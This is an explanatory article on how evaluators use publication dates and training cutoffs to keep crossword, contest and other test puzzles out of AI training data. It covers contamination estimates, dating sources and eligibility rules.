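# Using publication dates to keep test puzzles out of a system's training data

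## What a publication-date split is and why evaluators use one

A publication-date split divides material at a chosen date. Items published before that date may go into a system's training data, and evaluators test the system only on later items. The method suits puzzles well because crosswords, riddles, mathematics competitions and programming contests usually come out on a known day, and most of them eventually appear on the public web with their answers.

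The Berkeley Crossword Solver, a program that fills in American-style crosswords, is a simple case. For *Automated Crossword Solving* (2022), Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues collected clue-answer pairs from 26 sources and divided them by year. They used 6.4 million pairs from 1951 to 2019 for training, about 30,400 pairs from the 2020 *New York Times* puzzles for validation (tuning the program during development), and 21,300 pairs from the 2021 puzzles for the final test. The solver completed 82% of its *New York Times* test grids without a mistake.

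Wallace and colleagues said they split the puzzles by date to test how well the solver handled change over time, since crosswords take up new names and phrases every year. It sometimes failed, as when it wrote NAUCI for a clue whose answer was the immunologist Anthony Fauci. Preventing leaked answers was not their stated reason, but the split also kept the 2021 puzzles out of the training set, and that is why most evaluators who split by date do so now.

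### How a test puzzle gets into the training data

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. That text can include crossword archives, contest solutions and forum threads that explain riddles. Contamination means that a system's training data contains test puzzles, their answers, or close copies of either. The system can then answer by memorisation, recalling training text instead of working the puzzle out.

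Contamination can be partial, with the puzzle in the training data but not the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch three times, once on ordinary text, once on the same text plus the questions from four tests, and once on that text plus both the questions and the answers. Contaminated training raised the scores on all four tests.

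Much larger models now show clear signs of having trained on test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four public models with a few items from a test and let them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, together with the reference solutions. It did the same for 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The figures for another recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, were 9% and zero, so the problem varies widely between developers.

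The trouble for an evaluator is that a score carries no mark of how the system earned it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by reasoning through the questions and the other with the answer key. A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Suppose a system can work out a share *s* of the puzzles in a test, that a share *c* of the puzzles leaked into its training data, and that it answers leaked puzzles correctly at a rate *r*. Its score is then

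(1 − *c*) × *s* + *c* × *r*.

A system that can work out 40% of the puzzles, has trained on a quarter of them and recalls all of those perfectly will score 30% + 25% = 55%, the same as an uncontaminated system that can work out 55%. The evaluator sees only the score, which depends on the fraction of puzzles the system can work out, the fraction it trained on (*c*) and how well it recalls those. Evaluators use a publication-date split to try to make *c* zero.

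### What a random split lets through

Wallace and colleagues could have followed the field's usual practice of shuffling their clues and drawing the test set at random. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) wrote that language-model researchers generally split their web text at random, regardless of date, and argued that the resulting overlap in dates between training and test text made contamination more likely.

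The leak is easy to see in crosswords because setters reuse clues. The Pudding's *Oreos and the Art of Crossword Puzzle Construction* (2021) reports that the exact clue "Sandwich cookie" appeared more than 100 times in a database of over four million clues. If a random draw puts one of those appearances in the test set, nearly all the others will be in the training set.

In *PROVERB*, Keim, Shazeer and colleagues (1999) estimated this effect for an early crossword solver. They shuffled a database of 344,921 clue-answer pairs and calculated that it would already contain 34% of the pairs in a new puzzle. The overlap rose with the size of the database, and the Berkeley collection is more than eighteen times as large. When Keim and colleagues removed every component that relied on the database, the solver's share of correct words fell from 94.8% to 27.1%.

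Dates make a large difference to how much test puzzles overlap with training data. In *Cruciform*, Radev, Zhang and colleagues (2016) checked how many clue-answer pairs from various *New York Times* puzzles appeared in two clue databases they had downloaded in 2013 and 2014. The databases held about 80% of the pairs from two months of puzzles in 2008 and 2009, and between 26% and 29% of those from three months in 2015 and 2016. The study measured coverage and did not compare ways of splitting data, and part of the 80% presumably came from the databases having stored those very puzzles. Still, randomly splitting an archive merged from many sources carries much the same risk, since the same puzzle can enter from two sources and end up in both the training and test sets.

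A random split of the Berkeley clues would also have put other clues from 2020 and 2021 into the training data, very likely including some about Fauci. The solver would then have practiced on news from the year it was tested on.

Overlap between training and test puzzles can raise a score considerably. In *Cryptonite*, Efrat, Shaham and colleagues (2021) trained the same language model on two different splits of 523,114 cryptic crossword clues, each of which combines a definition with wordplay. The model solved 56.16% of the test clues on a random split, but 7.64% when no answer in the test set also occurred in training. A rule-based solver, which did not learn from the training clues, scored between 8% and 9% on both, so the two test sets were about equally hard. Many clues to the same answer are paraphrases of one another, and the model had apparently been copying answers from similar training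 clues.

A date split is a weaker filter than the split by answer that Efrat and colleagues used, because new crosswords mostly reuse old words. About 96% of the answers in the Berkeley solver's 2021 test had already appeared in its training set. That is hardly a leak in itself, since any solver has to know words. An old clue repeated with its old answer is more of a leak, but Wallace and colleagues do not report how often that happened. The 26% to 29% that Radev and colleagues found in the newer puzzles suggests it was not rare. A date split therefore removes copies of the test puzzles but leaves stock clues in the training data.

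### Why not search the training data instead?

Researchers who assemble their own training set can search it for the test items. In *Down and Across*, Kulshreshtha, Kovaleva and colleagues (2022) divided about nine thousand *New York Times* crosswords into training, validation and test puzzles. Some clues occurred in more than one group, so they deleted from the training data every clue-answer pair that also appeared in the validation or test puzzles.

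Someone testing a commercial model can rarely search its training data for the test puzzles, because most developers do not let outsiders see that data. Developers can search it themselves, usually by looking for a run of identical words or characters. Ravaut and colleagues recount that the makers of GPT-3 looked for 13 consecutive words in common and concluded that contaminated items had mostly made little difference to its results. But this kind of search misses reworded or translated puzzles, so some of the items counted as clean in such a comparison may be contaminated. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items, which pass this sort of filter, raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

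### The argument from dates and its conditions

The case for splitting by date rests on a simple fact: a text cannot contain a puzzle that nobody has yet published. Call the date of the newest material used at any stage of a system's training its training cutoff. If a puzzle and its answer first became public after that date, the training data cannot include them. Nor can it include a reworded version of them, since the rewording has to come later than the original. The evaluator needs no access to the training data to know this. (An older puzzle that happens to work the same way is a separate difficulty, and the argument does nothing about it.)

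Evaluators now use publication-date splits widely. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) checks its results on older crosswords against several hundred clues from British newspapers and a puzzle publisher, all dated after 20 May 2024. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two test collections that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) discusses, keep adding recently released questions and programming problems. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from biomedical research, uses only studies that first became public after June 2026, the latest cutoff that any developer of the tested models had announced. Its designers considered the easier option of telling a model to ignore whatever it learned after a certain date, but rejected it because models still use the later knowledge.

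The argument is sound only if three things hold.

The evaluator needs the correct training cutoff. Developers often publish one, but it may not cover all of training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), which reports a test on International Physics Olympiad problems, notes that such a date usually describes pre-training, the long first stage on bulk text. Post-training, the later stage that turns the result into a usable assistant, can bring in newer material. If the true cutoff is later than the evaluator believes, some of the test puzzles may be in the training data, which would make the score too high. If it is earlier, the harm is smaller, because the evaluator only discards puzzles that would have been safe to use.

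The puzzle also has to be new on its recorded date. Newspapers sometimes run old crosswords under new dates. Plagiarism Today's *The Great Crossword Plagiarism Scandal* (2016) describes a puzzle that *USA Today* first ran in 2004 and ran again, slightly altered, in 2008 and 2015. In a comparison of puzzles published since 2003, 16.0% of those in *USA Today* overlapped with earlier ones by more than a quarter. An evaluator who trusted the printed dates would have counted such puzzles as new. Reprints again raise the score, by an amount that depends on how many are in the test set and how well the system remembers the originals. The same problem occurs outside crosswords. *BioStudyBench* had to drop 95 candidate studies because earlier versions were already public.

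Finally, the system must not be able to look up the answer during the test. Many current systems can search the web, so they can find a solution posted that morning, whatever their training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, one that belongs to a particular run of a test and not to the puzzles. A publication-date split does not prevent it. A system with a search tool might score close to 100% on puzzles it cannot solve on its own, and the evaluator would have to read the record of the run to find out.

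Each of these failures raises the score, so a low score on puzzles published after the cutoff is fairly safe evidence that the system could not solve them under the test conditions. A high score is only as reliable as the evaluator's evidence that the cutoff and puzzle dates are correct and that the system did not look up the answers.

### Clean items and the detection of contamination

So far, the evaluator has used the date to pick clean test items. The evaluator reports the score on puzzles published after the cutoff and doesn't need older ones.

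Dates can also help detect contamination. The evaluator runs the system on puzzles from before and after the cutoff and compares the results. If the system does much better on the older puzzles, memorisation is a possible explanation. Ravaut and colleagues call this the most straightforward way to look for contamination through a system's scores. They cite several studies that found such a difference, and one on programming problems in which scores were sometimes better on the newer problems.

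Detection demands more than clean testing does. In the terms used earlier, suppose that the system can work out a share *s*₁ of the older puzzles and *s*₂ of the newer ones, and that only older puzzles have leaked. The difference between the two scores is then

*c* × (*r* − *s*₁) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Only the first part comes from contamination. The second is the difference in how hard the two groups are for this system, and it disappears only if they are equally hard. There is good reason to doubt that they will be. Lazaridou and colleagues tested two language models on the same news articles from 2018 and 2019. One had trained on text up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, including other articles from the test period. The model with the older training text was up to 16% worse at predicting the articles, by a standard measure of next-word prediction. Neither model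 had trained on the test articles, so the gap came from changes in the world after September 2017.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after the model's stated cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5. Although the difference was small, the paper concluded that the comparison could not put a limit on the effect of contamination in either direction, because the two groups also differed in the number of papers they covered and perhaps in the difficulty of their topics.

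## Finding the last date of the training data

Evidence for a system's training cutoff comes from the developer's statement, tests of the system's knowledge, and the date the developer released the version under test. The resulting dates often differ, sometimes by more than a year, and the release date is the easiest to defend.

### The release date as a bound

An evaluator who tests a language model only on puzzles published after the model's release does not need to know its training cutoff. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called its weights, and they do not change until someone trains it again. Weights released on 1 September therefore cannot contain a puzzle first written down on 2 September, whatever the developer discloses about its data.

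In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) call the release date a hard upper bound on the last date of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can keep the files and test the same weights a year later. The release date is less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers, because the developer could replace the weights and keep the name.

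The evaluator therefore has to check what a model's name refers to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to never changing the weights behind a full model ID and to releasing every update under a new one. For some older models it also accepts short aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the most recent dated version. A test run under an alias could use newer weights than the evaluator intended, so the full ID is the one to use and record. Anthropic sometimes changes the software around the weights, such as safety filters. These changes can slightly alter the model's behaviour but add nothing to its training data.

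If the evaluator cannot establish that the model's weights have stayed fixed since release, they cannot rely on the release date. The only safe puzzles are then those published after the developer's last chance to update the model, which in practice means on the day of the test.

An evaluator who uses only puzzles published after a model's release has none to test on that day, and an annual contest may not supply any for months. This rule also excludes every puzzle published between the end of data collection and the release. OpenAI released its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 5 August 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues list its stated cutoff as July 2024, so the evaluator loses about 370 daily crosswords and a full year of contests. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the evaluator loses only four weeks of puzzles.

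A puzzle first published after the last date of the training data could still be in that data if the developer got it privately. Developers also train on private material, and a setter or contest organiser may have written a puzzle months before publishing it. This is probably rare for newspaper crosswords, but it is a reason to ask who had access to a contest's problems before they were published.

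### What developers state

An evaluator who needs to keep those puzzles has to rely on the stated cutoff, and a model may have more than one. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* listed two for each model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of data used. These were August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and February 2025 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, both were January 2026.

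A split by publication date depends on the later date, when the training data ends, rather than the earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. People keep writing about an event for months, so a model trained on data up to January will probably have seen few accounts of what happened in December. Its knowledge of December is then unreliable, which matters to someone asking about the news. But a puzzle can leak into the training data through a single page, so even sparse coverage of a month matters to an evaluator. One who took August 2025, the earlier date, as the cutoff for Sonnet 4.6 would have counted five months of puzzles as new when the model could have trained on any of them.

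The training-data date is easy to confuse with the reliable-knowledge date. On a help page, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as trained on data up to August 2025, which its developer documentation lists as the reliable-knowledge date. For Haiku 4.5, the same help page gave July 2025, which is the training-data date. Stated dates can also change after release. In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the knowledge of its Claude 4 models as most reliable up to March 2025, but its later documentation gives January as the reliable-knowledge date and March as the training-data date.

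The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a single date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It directs readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website for the two separate cutoffs. An evaluator should look up the training-data date there before relying on the June date.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the month and year in which the developer last collected or obtained training data, and whether the model continues to train on new data after that date. The summary should cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. A collection date suits this purpose well because data collected by then can't include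 pages created later.

The dates published for a single model can differ by months. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the launch of Claude Opus 5, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) dates the model's latest training data to July, the month of release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives about May 2026 as the end of web crawling and August as the latest data collection.

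| Model | Earlier date in circulation | Latest data collection in the EU summary | Placed on the EU market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about May 2026 (end of web crawling) | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 ("knowledge cutoff") | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Apertus 1.5 | none | 28 April 2026 (first stage of training only) | 14 July 2026 |

These entries still need careful reading. OpenAI's wording, "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", is loose, but the template asks for the latest date, so the natural reading is that 6 August is that date. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 models, gives a cutoff of 28 April for pre-training and no date for later stages. An evaluator who used 28 April as the cutoff for all training would be assuming that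 the later stages used nothing newer.

Many models have no summary that outsiders can find. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models for which its researchers could not find a summary, though they believe the law requires one. These models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

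### Later training stages and later versions

Newer puzzles are most likely to enter the training data during post-training, because much of the material used there is questions with good answers, the same form a puzzle takes. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists prompts and human preferences used in reinforcement learning (training by reward), and chats from users who allow their use. OpenAI may train on conversations from its own products, depending on users' settings, and uses tasks written by hired professionals. A user who pastes a contest problem into a chat the morning it is published and discusses the solution could be supplying training data.

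GPT-6 Astra's last data collection came at least two months after its web crawl ended. A contest problem published in mid-July 2026 would count as new by the crawl date, but it could have entered the training data through any source still being collected. OpenAI does not disclose what data it collected in August, so an evaluator cannot rule this out.

Developers can also keep training a model after its release. If they do, the Commission tells them in its notice to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change its content, so the published date may be almost six months behind the model. OpenAI applies its disclosures about the types and quantities of GPT-6 Astra's data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the August date may not hold for a later release. The evaluator needs the dates for the exact version under test.

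### Measuring what a model has read

Researchers have also tried to recover the cutoff from the model itself. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for a cutoff found this way, and defined it separately for each source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

Their main test used Wikipedia, whose pages change constantly. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then ran the opening of every version, 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model and measured its perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well. If a model gives the *i*-th token a probability *p*ᵢ, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of *N* tokens is

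exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and averaged the rest. They rescaled the averages so that each model's best month scored 0 and its worst scored 1. They treated the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point was often broad, so they advised reading the result as a range of dates.

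The method worked very well on three models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for exactly that month. RedPajama was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Because these training sets are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They searched nearly four trillion tokens for passages resembling their Wikipedia pages, matched each passage to the closest monthly version of the page, and found two causes.

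- Developers try to remove duplicate text before training, but their filters miss many copies. Two versions of a page may differ only in spacing or citation numbers and both survive. The older versions pile up and outweigh the newest one.
- New web crawls contain a great deal of old text. A 2023 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, includes copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

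The Pile's makers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The position of the low point thus depends on which version of Wikipedia is most common in the data, not on which is newest.

Puzzles resemble news articles more than Wikipedia pages, since each is usually published once. Cheng and colleagues ran a second test on *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, to find when perplexity began to rise. For the Pile models, it rose in early 2020, when their last web crawl ended. An evaluator could try the same test with a long-running puzzle column, but only if the model's token probabilities are available, which they aren't for many commercial models. Results on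 closed models are also hard to confirm. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone recalls that the team analysed some but could not verify the findings as it could for a model with open data.

### Asking dated questions

LLMLagBench, a test built by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only the model's answers. It has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. The researchers chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when an actor died. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

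The researchers put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that looks for sudden shifts in the average. It adds a penalty for each extra shift, so it ignores most random variation. It can find more than one shift, which is useful if different stages of training ended at different times. The researchers also counted refusals, because a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data include them.

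xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on questions up to late 2024. The algorithm then placed breaks in November 2024 and at the start of January 2025, and refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. This fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023, at least a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B was further off, answering September 2021 when its stated cutoff was July 2024. A model has no access to its training records, so its answer is presumably guessed from the text it trained on or learned in post-training. Evaluators should not use the model's answer to set a date.

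Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful check on the measurement. Its scores fell slightly on questions about news from February 2023 and collapsed on those about news from mid-December 2024. The second drop is close to the reliable-knowledge date of January 2025 in Anthropic's documentation, but about three months before the training data ended in March 2025. It apparently marks the point where news coverage in the training data became thin, and the test missed any coverage after that.

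### Why an early effective cutoff proves so little

RedPajama is the clearest example of an effective cutoff that differs from the training cutoff. Its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019, but its training data contained Wikipedia text from 2023. An evaluator who relied on the effective cutoff would have accepted nearly four years of possibly contaminated puzzles.

Better measurements would not solve the problem. Both methods average over many documents or questions, but contamination can come from a single page. A model that doesn't know recent news may still have seen recent puzzles, because a developer could add this summer's contest problems in post-training without adding any newspapers. A small model, or one that has learned to refuse, may fail to answer questions even about events covered in its training data. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged only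 0.36 out of 2 on events before its measured cutoff. Training on a puzzle may also make it easier for a model to answer, even if the model cannot recall the puzzle on request.

Knowledge of later events can show that a stated cutoff is too early. For one version of GPT-3.5, Pęzik and colleagues list a stated cutoff of September 2021 but found a second break in April 2022, which suggests that the training data included some later material. A few correct answers are not enough to show this, however. Another model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which the researchers attributed to guessing and grading errors.

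### Choosing a date and a safety margin

A knowledge test can thus move the assumed cutoff later but never earlier. The rest of the rule follows from how the other dates behave. Let *R* be the release date of the exact, fixed version under test. Let *L* be the latest date supported by any credible evidence: the developer's training-data date, the EU summary, or consistent knowledge of later events. When a source gives only a month, the evaluator should take its last day. Let *m* be the safety margin, extra time to allow for errors. The test window can then open after

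the earlier of *R* and *L* + *m*.

If enough puzzles have appeared since the release, the evaluator should use *R*, which needs no margin for errors in the training cutoff. The margin matters when the evaluator needs puzzles from before the release. The next section covers errors in the puzzles' own dates.

The right length for *m* depends mainly on whether *L* covers all of training. If the developer states a latest collection date for every stage, a few weeks should be enough to allow for imprecise wording. If the date describes only pre-training or web crawling, the margin has to cover the later stages as well. GPT-6 Astra's data collection ran two to three months past its crawl, so three months is a sensible minimum, though one model is weak evidence. If the later stages are undated and a leak would change the conclusion, the evaluator should wait for the release date.

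For GPT-6 Astra, *L* is 6 August 2026 and *R* is 3 September. A four-week margin already reaches the release date, so the window opens at the release. For Apertus 1.5, three months from 28 April would run past the release on 14 July, so the window again opens at the release. For GPT-OSS-120B, the evaluator can choose to start before the release. With *L* at 31 July 2024 and a three-month margin, the window opens in November 2024 and adds about nine months of puzzles. Post-training may have used something from those months, so the evaluator should report the score on puzzles published after the release separately.

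An evaluator who compares several systems on the same puzzles should find the last date of each system's training data and use the latest one. Otherwise the newest system may have trained on puzzles that are new to the others, and any lead it has could come from contamination.

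## Dating the puzzles and choosing the test window

Once the evaluator has the system's training cutoff, they need puzzles that first appeared after it. Publishers differ in how accurately they date puzzles, how many they produce and how well they check the answers. Many puzzles also have several dates, and only the date a puzzle first appeared is safe to use.

### Sources of dated puzzles

A daily newspaper crossword has a printed date and an official solution, and a single newspaper supplies a lot of material. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) tested a program for solving British cryptic crosswords on the daily puzzles in the London *Times* from 19 May to 9 October 2026. Of the 138 puzzles, 132 were usable, and these contained 3,876 clues. That is about 28 usable puzzles and 820 clues a month.

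At first, Chatterjee graded some of the program's answers against provisional solutions that a language model had extracted. When the official solutions replaced these, 19 of the 21 answers marked wrong in the first seven weeks turned out to be right. The main weakness of crosswords as test puzzles is that clues and whole puzzles are reused, as described earlier.

Daily word games such as Wordle also have a fixed date and a fixed answer for each puzzle, but each game supplies only about 30 puzzles a month. Wordle's answers are all five-letter words, so the only new information in a puzzle is which word belongs to which day. The original version also included its list of future answers in the web page's code, so each answer was public long before the date on its puzzle.

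Mathematics contests take place on known dates and their organisers check the answers, but the problems come in bursts. The AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament, two American contests that evaluators often use, both fall in February. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used problems from several years of olympiads and similar contests, but only 29 of them came from 2025 contests.

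Programming contests start at an exact minute, and a large contest site may hold several rounds a month. The organisers check solutions by running them on hidden tests, which is convenient but can let wrong programs through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment that gave a widely used set of programming exercises 80 times as many tests. Success rates for the same programs fell by up to 29% in relative terms.

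On question-and-answer sites, users post puzzles for one another. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) found 139 usable puzzles from May 2026 and 115 from June on one such site, where the poster marks the correct answer. The site records the exact time of each post, but a user can post a century-old riddle and it will still have this year's timestamp.

| Source | What the date shows | Supply per month | Who checks the answer | Reuse |
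|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper crosswords | day of printing | about 28 puzzles from one newspaper | the newspaper | stock clues common, some reprints |
| Daily word games | day of play | about 30 from one game | the publisher | answers drawn from a limited set of words |
| Mathematics contests | day of the contest | none in many months, then many at once | the organisers | some problems resemble older ones |
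| Programming contests | minute the round starts | often dozens on a large site | automatic tests | standard tasks recur |
| Question-and-answer sites | time of the post | 115 to 139 on one site | the person who posted the puzzle | users can repost old puzzles |

Programming contests are probably the best source for an evaluator who can run code, because their problems have exact dates and new ones appear regularly. Crosswords are the closest equivalent for language puzzles. Question-and-answer sites offer more variety than either, but their dates are the weakest evidence of whether a puzzle is new.

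### Which date counts

The evaluator needs the first public date, the earliest on which the public could read the puzzle or its answer. The puzzle usually appears first, and its date applies even if the official solution comes out a day or a week later, because readers may post their own solutions within hours.

A benchmark (a published collection of test items) may be released long after its puzzles were first published. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained language models to resist misleading hints and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. One of these, IMO-Bench, came out on 3 November 2025, after every model they had started from was released. But its makers built it from olympiad-level problems, and Zhang and colleagues did not treat every problem in it as newly created. To use IMO-Bench as clean test material, an evaluator would have to trace each problem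 to its original contest and year.

Tests of programming systems are often built from issues, which are bug reports or requests that people file about a piece of software. The software's repository has its own creation date, and one of Jarmak's evaluation tools uses that date to classify a task as older or newer than the cutoff. Jarmak notes that this is too coarse, since a repository can be years older than the issue. The error puts new issues in the old group, which wastes clean tasks and makes any comparison between the groups less clear.

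Even the date on the issue may be later than the problem's first public appearance. The issue's author may have discussed the problem in a public chat before filing it, or the code may have appeared earlier on another site. Jarmak lets whoever maintains the test choose which event to date from, provided they keep enough evidence to revisit the choice.

The dates for a single item can be far apart, as an audit of protein-design data shows. In *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write rules for choosing which designed proteins would stick to a target. The correct answers were laboratory results, some from public competitions. Competition pages sometimes still described an earlier stage of the contest after the results had come out, so Lee and colleagues used the date marked "Results released"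 where there was one.

The paper describing the data from another of their sources appeared on 24 November 2025, but files with the results had been online since 27 October. An evaluator who relied on the paper's date would have dated the results four weeks too late. A system whose training data ended in mid-November could have trained on those results, and the evaluator would still have counted them as new.

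Nobody can work out laboratory results from the question, so the date of the results matters more than it does for a crossword, though the date of the question still matters. When Lee and colleagues selected targets for a model with a later cutoff, they kept those whose candidate designs and results had both become public after that cutoff. They left out four targets whose results dated from October 2025, also after the cutoff, apparently because the designs were older.

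When the evidence supports two dates, the evaluator should use the earlier one, because if the cutoff falls between them, the later date could let in a contaminated puzzle. Lee and colleagues had one collection whose files carried timestamps consistent with 1 October 2025, but they dated it 6 October, the day the hosting site launched, and called this the conservative choice. This made no difference to their test, because both dates fell after the cutoff.

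Databases can also contain dates that nobody checked. *BioStudyBench* reports records that were dated 1 January 2026 because the actual date was missing. A cluster of puzzles dated to the first day of a year or month suggests the same fault. The evaluator should check the dates on the original pages or drop those puzzles.

### Edits and time zones

Users can edit puzzles on websites after they appear, for example to correct a typo, add a hint or replace a clue that did not work. A puzzle keeps its first public date after small edits like these, because a system trained on the original version has trained on essentially the same puzzle. If an edit changes the answer, it is safer to leave the puzzle out because most of its text is still old, although the evaluator could argue that it is new from the day of the edit.

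Edits can also change the puzzle text the system is given in the test. A puzzle that no one solved in May might have three hints added by June, which would make it easier. The evaluator should therefore save the exact text used and the date it was copied.

Time zones rarely shift a date by more than a day. Wordle changes at midnight on the player's own clock, so the puzzle for 1 July first appears at 10:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 30 June, in the part of Kiribati that is 14 hours ahead of UTC. An evaluator can convert times to UTC where the source gives them, and leave a day or two of extra margin where it gives only a date. This matters mainly when the test window opens right after a system's release. Developers usually state training cutoffs by month, which creates far more uncertainty than time zones do.

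### Who had the puzzle before publication

Some people see a puzzle before it is published. An editor checks a crossword, test-solvers try contest problems, and organisers may send files to a printer or a website weeks ahead. The International Mathematical Olympiad keeps its shortlist of candidate problems confidential until the next year's contest, though national teams can use the problems for training in the meantime. Some of those problems are therefore a year old and known to many people when they become public.

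This circulation matters only if the puzzle reaches a developer before publication, which Jarmak warns may happen. It can happen without any arrangement between the developer and the organisers. For example, a contest setter might paste a draft into a chatbot to see whether it can solve the problem, and the developer may train on users' chats.

The evaluator can ask who saw the puzzles and whether anyone tried them on a commercial model. They can also choose puzzles that never circulated widely. The best arrangement is to give the system each puzzle at the same moment as everyone else. At the *Times* Crossword Championship on 10 October 2026, Chatterjee's program received each round's puzzle file at the human contestants' starting bell and solved all seven puzzles without a mistake.

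If the evaluator cannot find out whether a source's puzzles circulated privately before publication, leaving a longer gap between the training cutoff and the test window helps. For example, if puzzles circulate for up to three months before publication, one published two months after the cutoff might have been circulating before it. A puzzle published four months after the cutoff would have started circulating at least a month after it.

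### The eligibility rule

Let *d* be the puzzle's first public date, *c* the system's training cutoff and *g* the safety margin. The puzzle may test the system only if

*d* > *c* + *g*.

Jarmak gives the same rule without the margin. Here *c* is either the release date or the latest date that the evidence supports (*R* and *L* in the previous section). The margin *g* has to be the sum of any allowance for an uncertain cutoff (the earlier *m*) and the allowance for the puzzle's own date, because both errors can occur at once. If the true cutoff may be a month later than *c*, and the puzzles may have circulated for three months before publication, *g* should be four months. Even an evaluator who uses the release date needs the allowance for the puzzles' dates.

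Whether a puzzle counts as "post-cutoff" depends on the system being tested. Zhang and colleagues used the AIME contests of February 2025 and February 2026. The 2025 contest came after the release of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in September 2024, but before the release of the newer Qwen3 models in August 2025. Its problems are therefore clean for Qwen2.5-7B but possibly contaminated for the Qwen3 models. The 2026 problems are clean for all of them.

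The cutoff also has to account for any training the evaluator has added to the system under test. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen models further, partly on a collection of problems published with a paper in March 2025, a month after the 2025 AIME. The original Qwen2.5-7B was released before that exam, so it had not trained on the exam's problems, but the retrained version could have. Someone would have to search the collection to find out.

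When several systems share the same puzzles, the latest cutoff decides. With cutoffs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and the same margin for each, a puzzle is eligible only if

*d* > max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) + *g*.

If the margins differ, the evaluator adds each margin to its own cutoff first and then takes the latest result.

### How the newest system shrinks the window

Suppose a source supplies 60 usable puzzles a month, and an evaluator collects them up to 30 November 2026. The margin is one month. The three hypothetical systems have cutoffs at the end of December 2025, March 2026 and July 2026.

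| System | Training cutoff | Window opens | Months available | Puzzles | 95% margin of error for a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 December 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 10 | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| B | 31 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | 420 | ±4.8 points |
| C | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 | 180 | ±7.3 points |

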